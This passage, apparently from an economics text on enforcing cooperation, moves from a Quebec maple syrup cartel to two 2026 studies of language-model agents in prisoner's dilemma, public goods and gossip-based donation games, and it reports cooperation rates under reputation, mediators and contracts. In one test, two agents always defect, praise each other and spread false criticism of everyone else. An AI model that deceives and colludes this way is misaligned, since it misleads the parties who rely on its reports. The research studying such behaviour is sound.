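The Quebec maple syrup federation, with more than 7,000 producers, has the separate information about each member that, according to the theory, a large group needs. Each producer has a quota, and the federation controls bulk sales, so it can compare each producer's expected output with what they delivered. Penalties range from fines, which end once paid, to the permanent loss of a farm, so they can be fitted to the offence, unlike a price war.

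Even with legal backing, the federation cannot count the syrup that producers sell secretly, so the share of cheating it detects is unknown. The first best also depends on whose payoffs are included. For the producers it is the highest joint profit, but that profit comes partly from higher prices, and customers would be better off if the producers cooperated less well.

### Language-model agents

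Researchers can place the same language models in different enforcement systems. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

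Under repetition, a model met the same partners again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met new partners each round and saw their recent history. In one version, it also saw the history of the players they had dealt with. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all can see in advance. Contracts commit players to payments that depend on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

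| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps. Less capable models disappeared, and the remaining ones cooperated almost fully. The researchers could not construct the same test for reputation.

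Mediators and contracts did better partly because they bind the players, and so supply the outside enforcement that reputation is supposed to replace. Among the mechanisms without such enforcement, reputation did much worse than repetition, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that both can support full cooperation when the chance of continuing is high enough. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A good record brought no benefit, so the models had no reason to build one. This may explain why reputation did worse. More information, a longer history and a higher chance of continuing each lowered the scores further. Theory gives no reason why a higher chance of continuing should reduce cooperation, so the failure probably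 lies in how these models use records.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from gossip. In their main game, a donor can give up some payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit, and no two agents meet twice. After each meeting, the recipient sends the whole community a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. They tested eight models, again instructed to pursue their own interest.

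Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, every model helped in most cases, from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Qwen3-235B helped 69% of the time and o4-mini 98%. Models built for reasoning also responded to incentives, mostly refusing to help when the game had a known end or when future payoffs counted for little.

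When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped, the other agents punished it individually, helping it less and less as bad reports accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a simple good-or-bad mark sharply reduced cooperation when the agents shared no convention about what the mark meant. For some models, it did so even when they shared one.

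This gossip reaches everyone at once, like a public record that victims write, so it avoids the delay that limits word of mouth in a large population. Each agent also acted as donor only four times, so the results do not show whether cooperation would last for a hundred rounds, the usual length of Duffy and Ochs's sessions.
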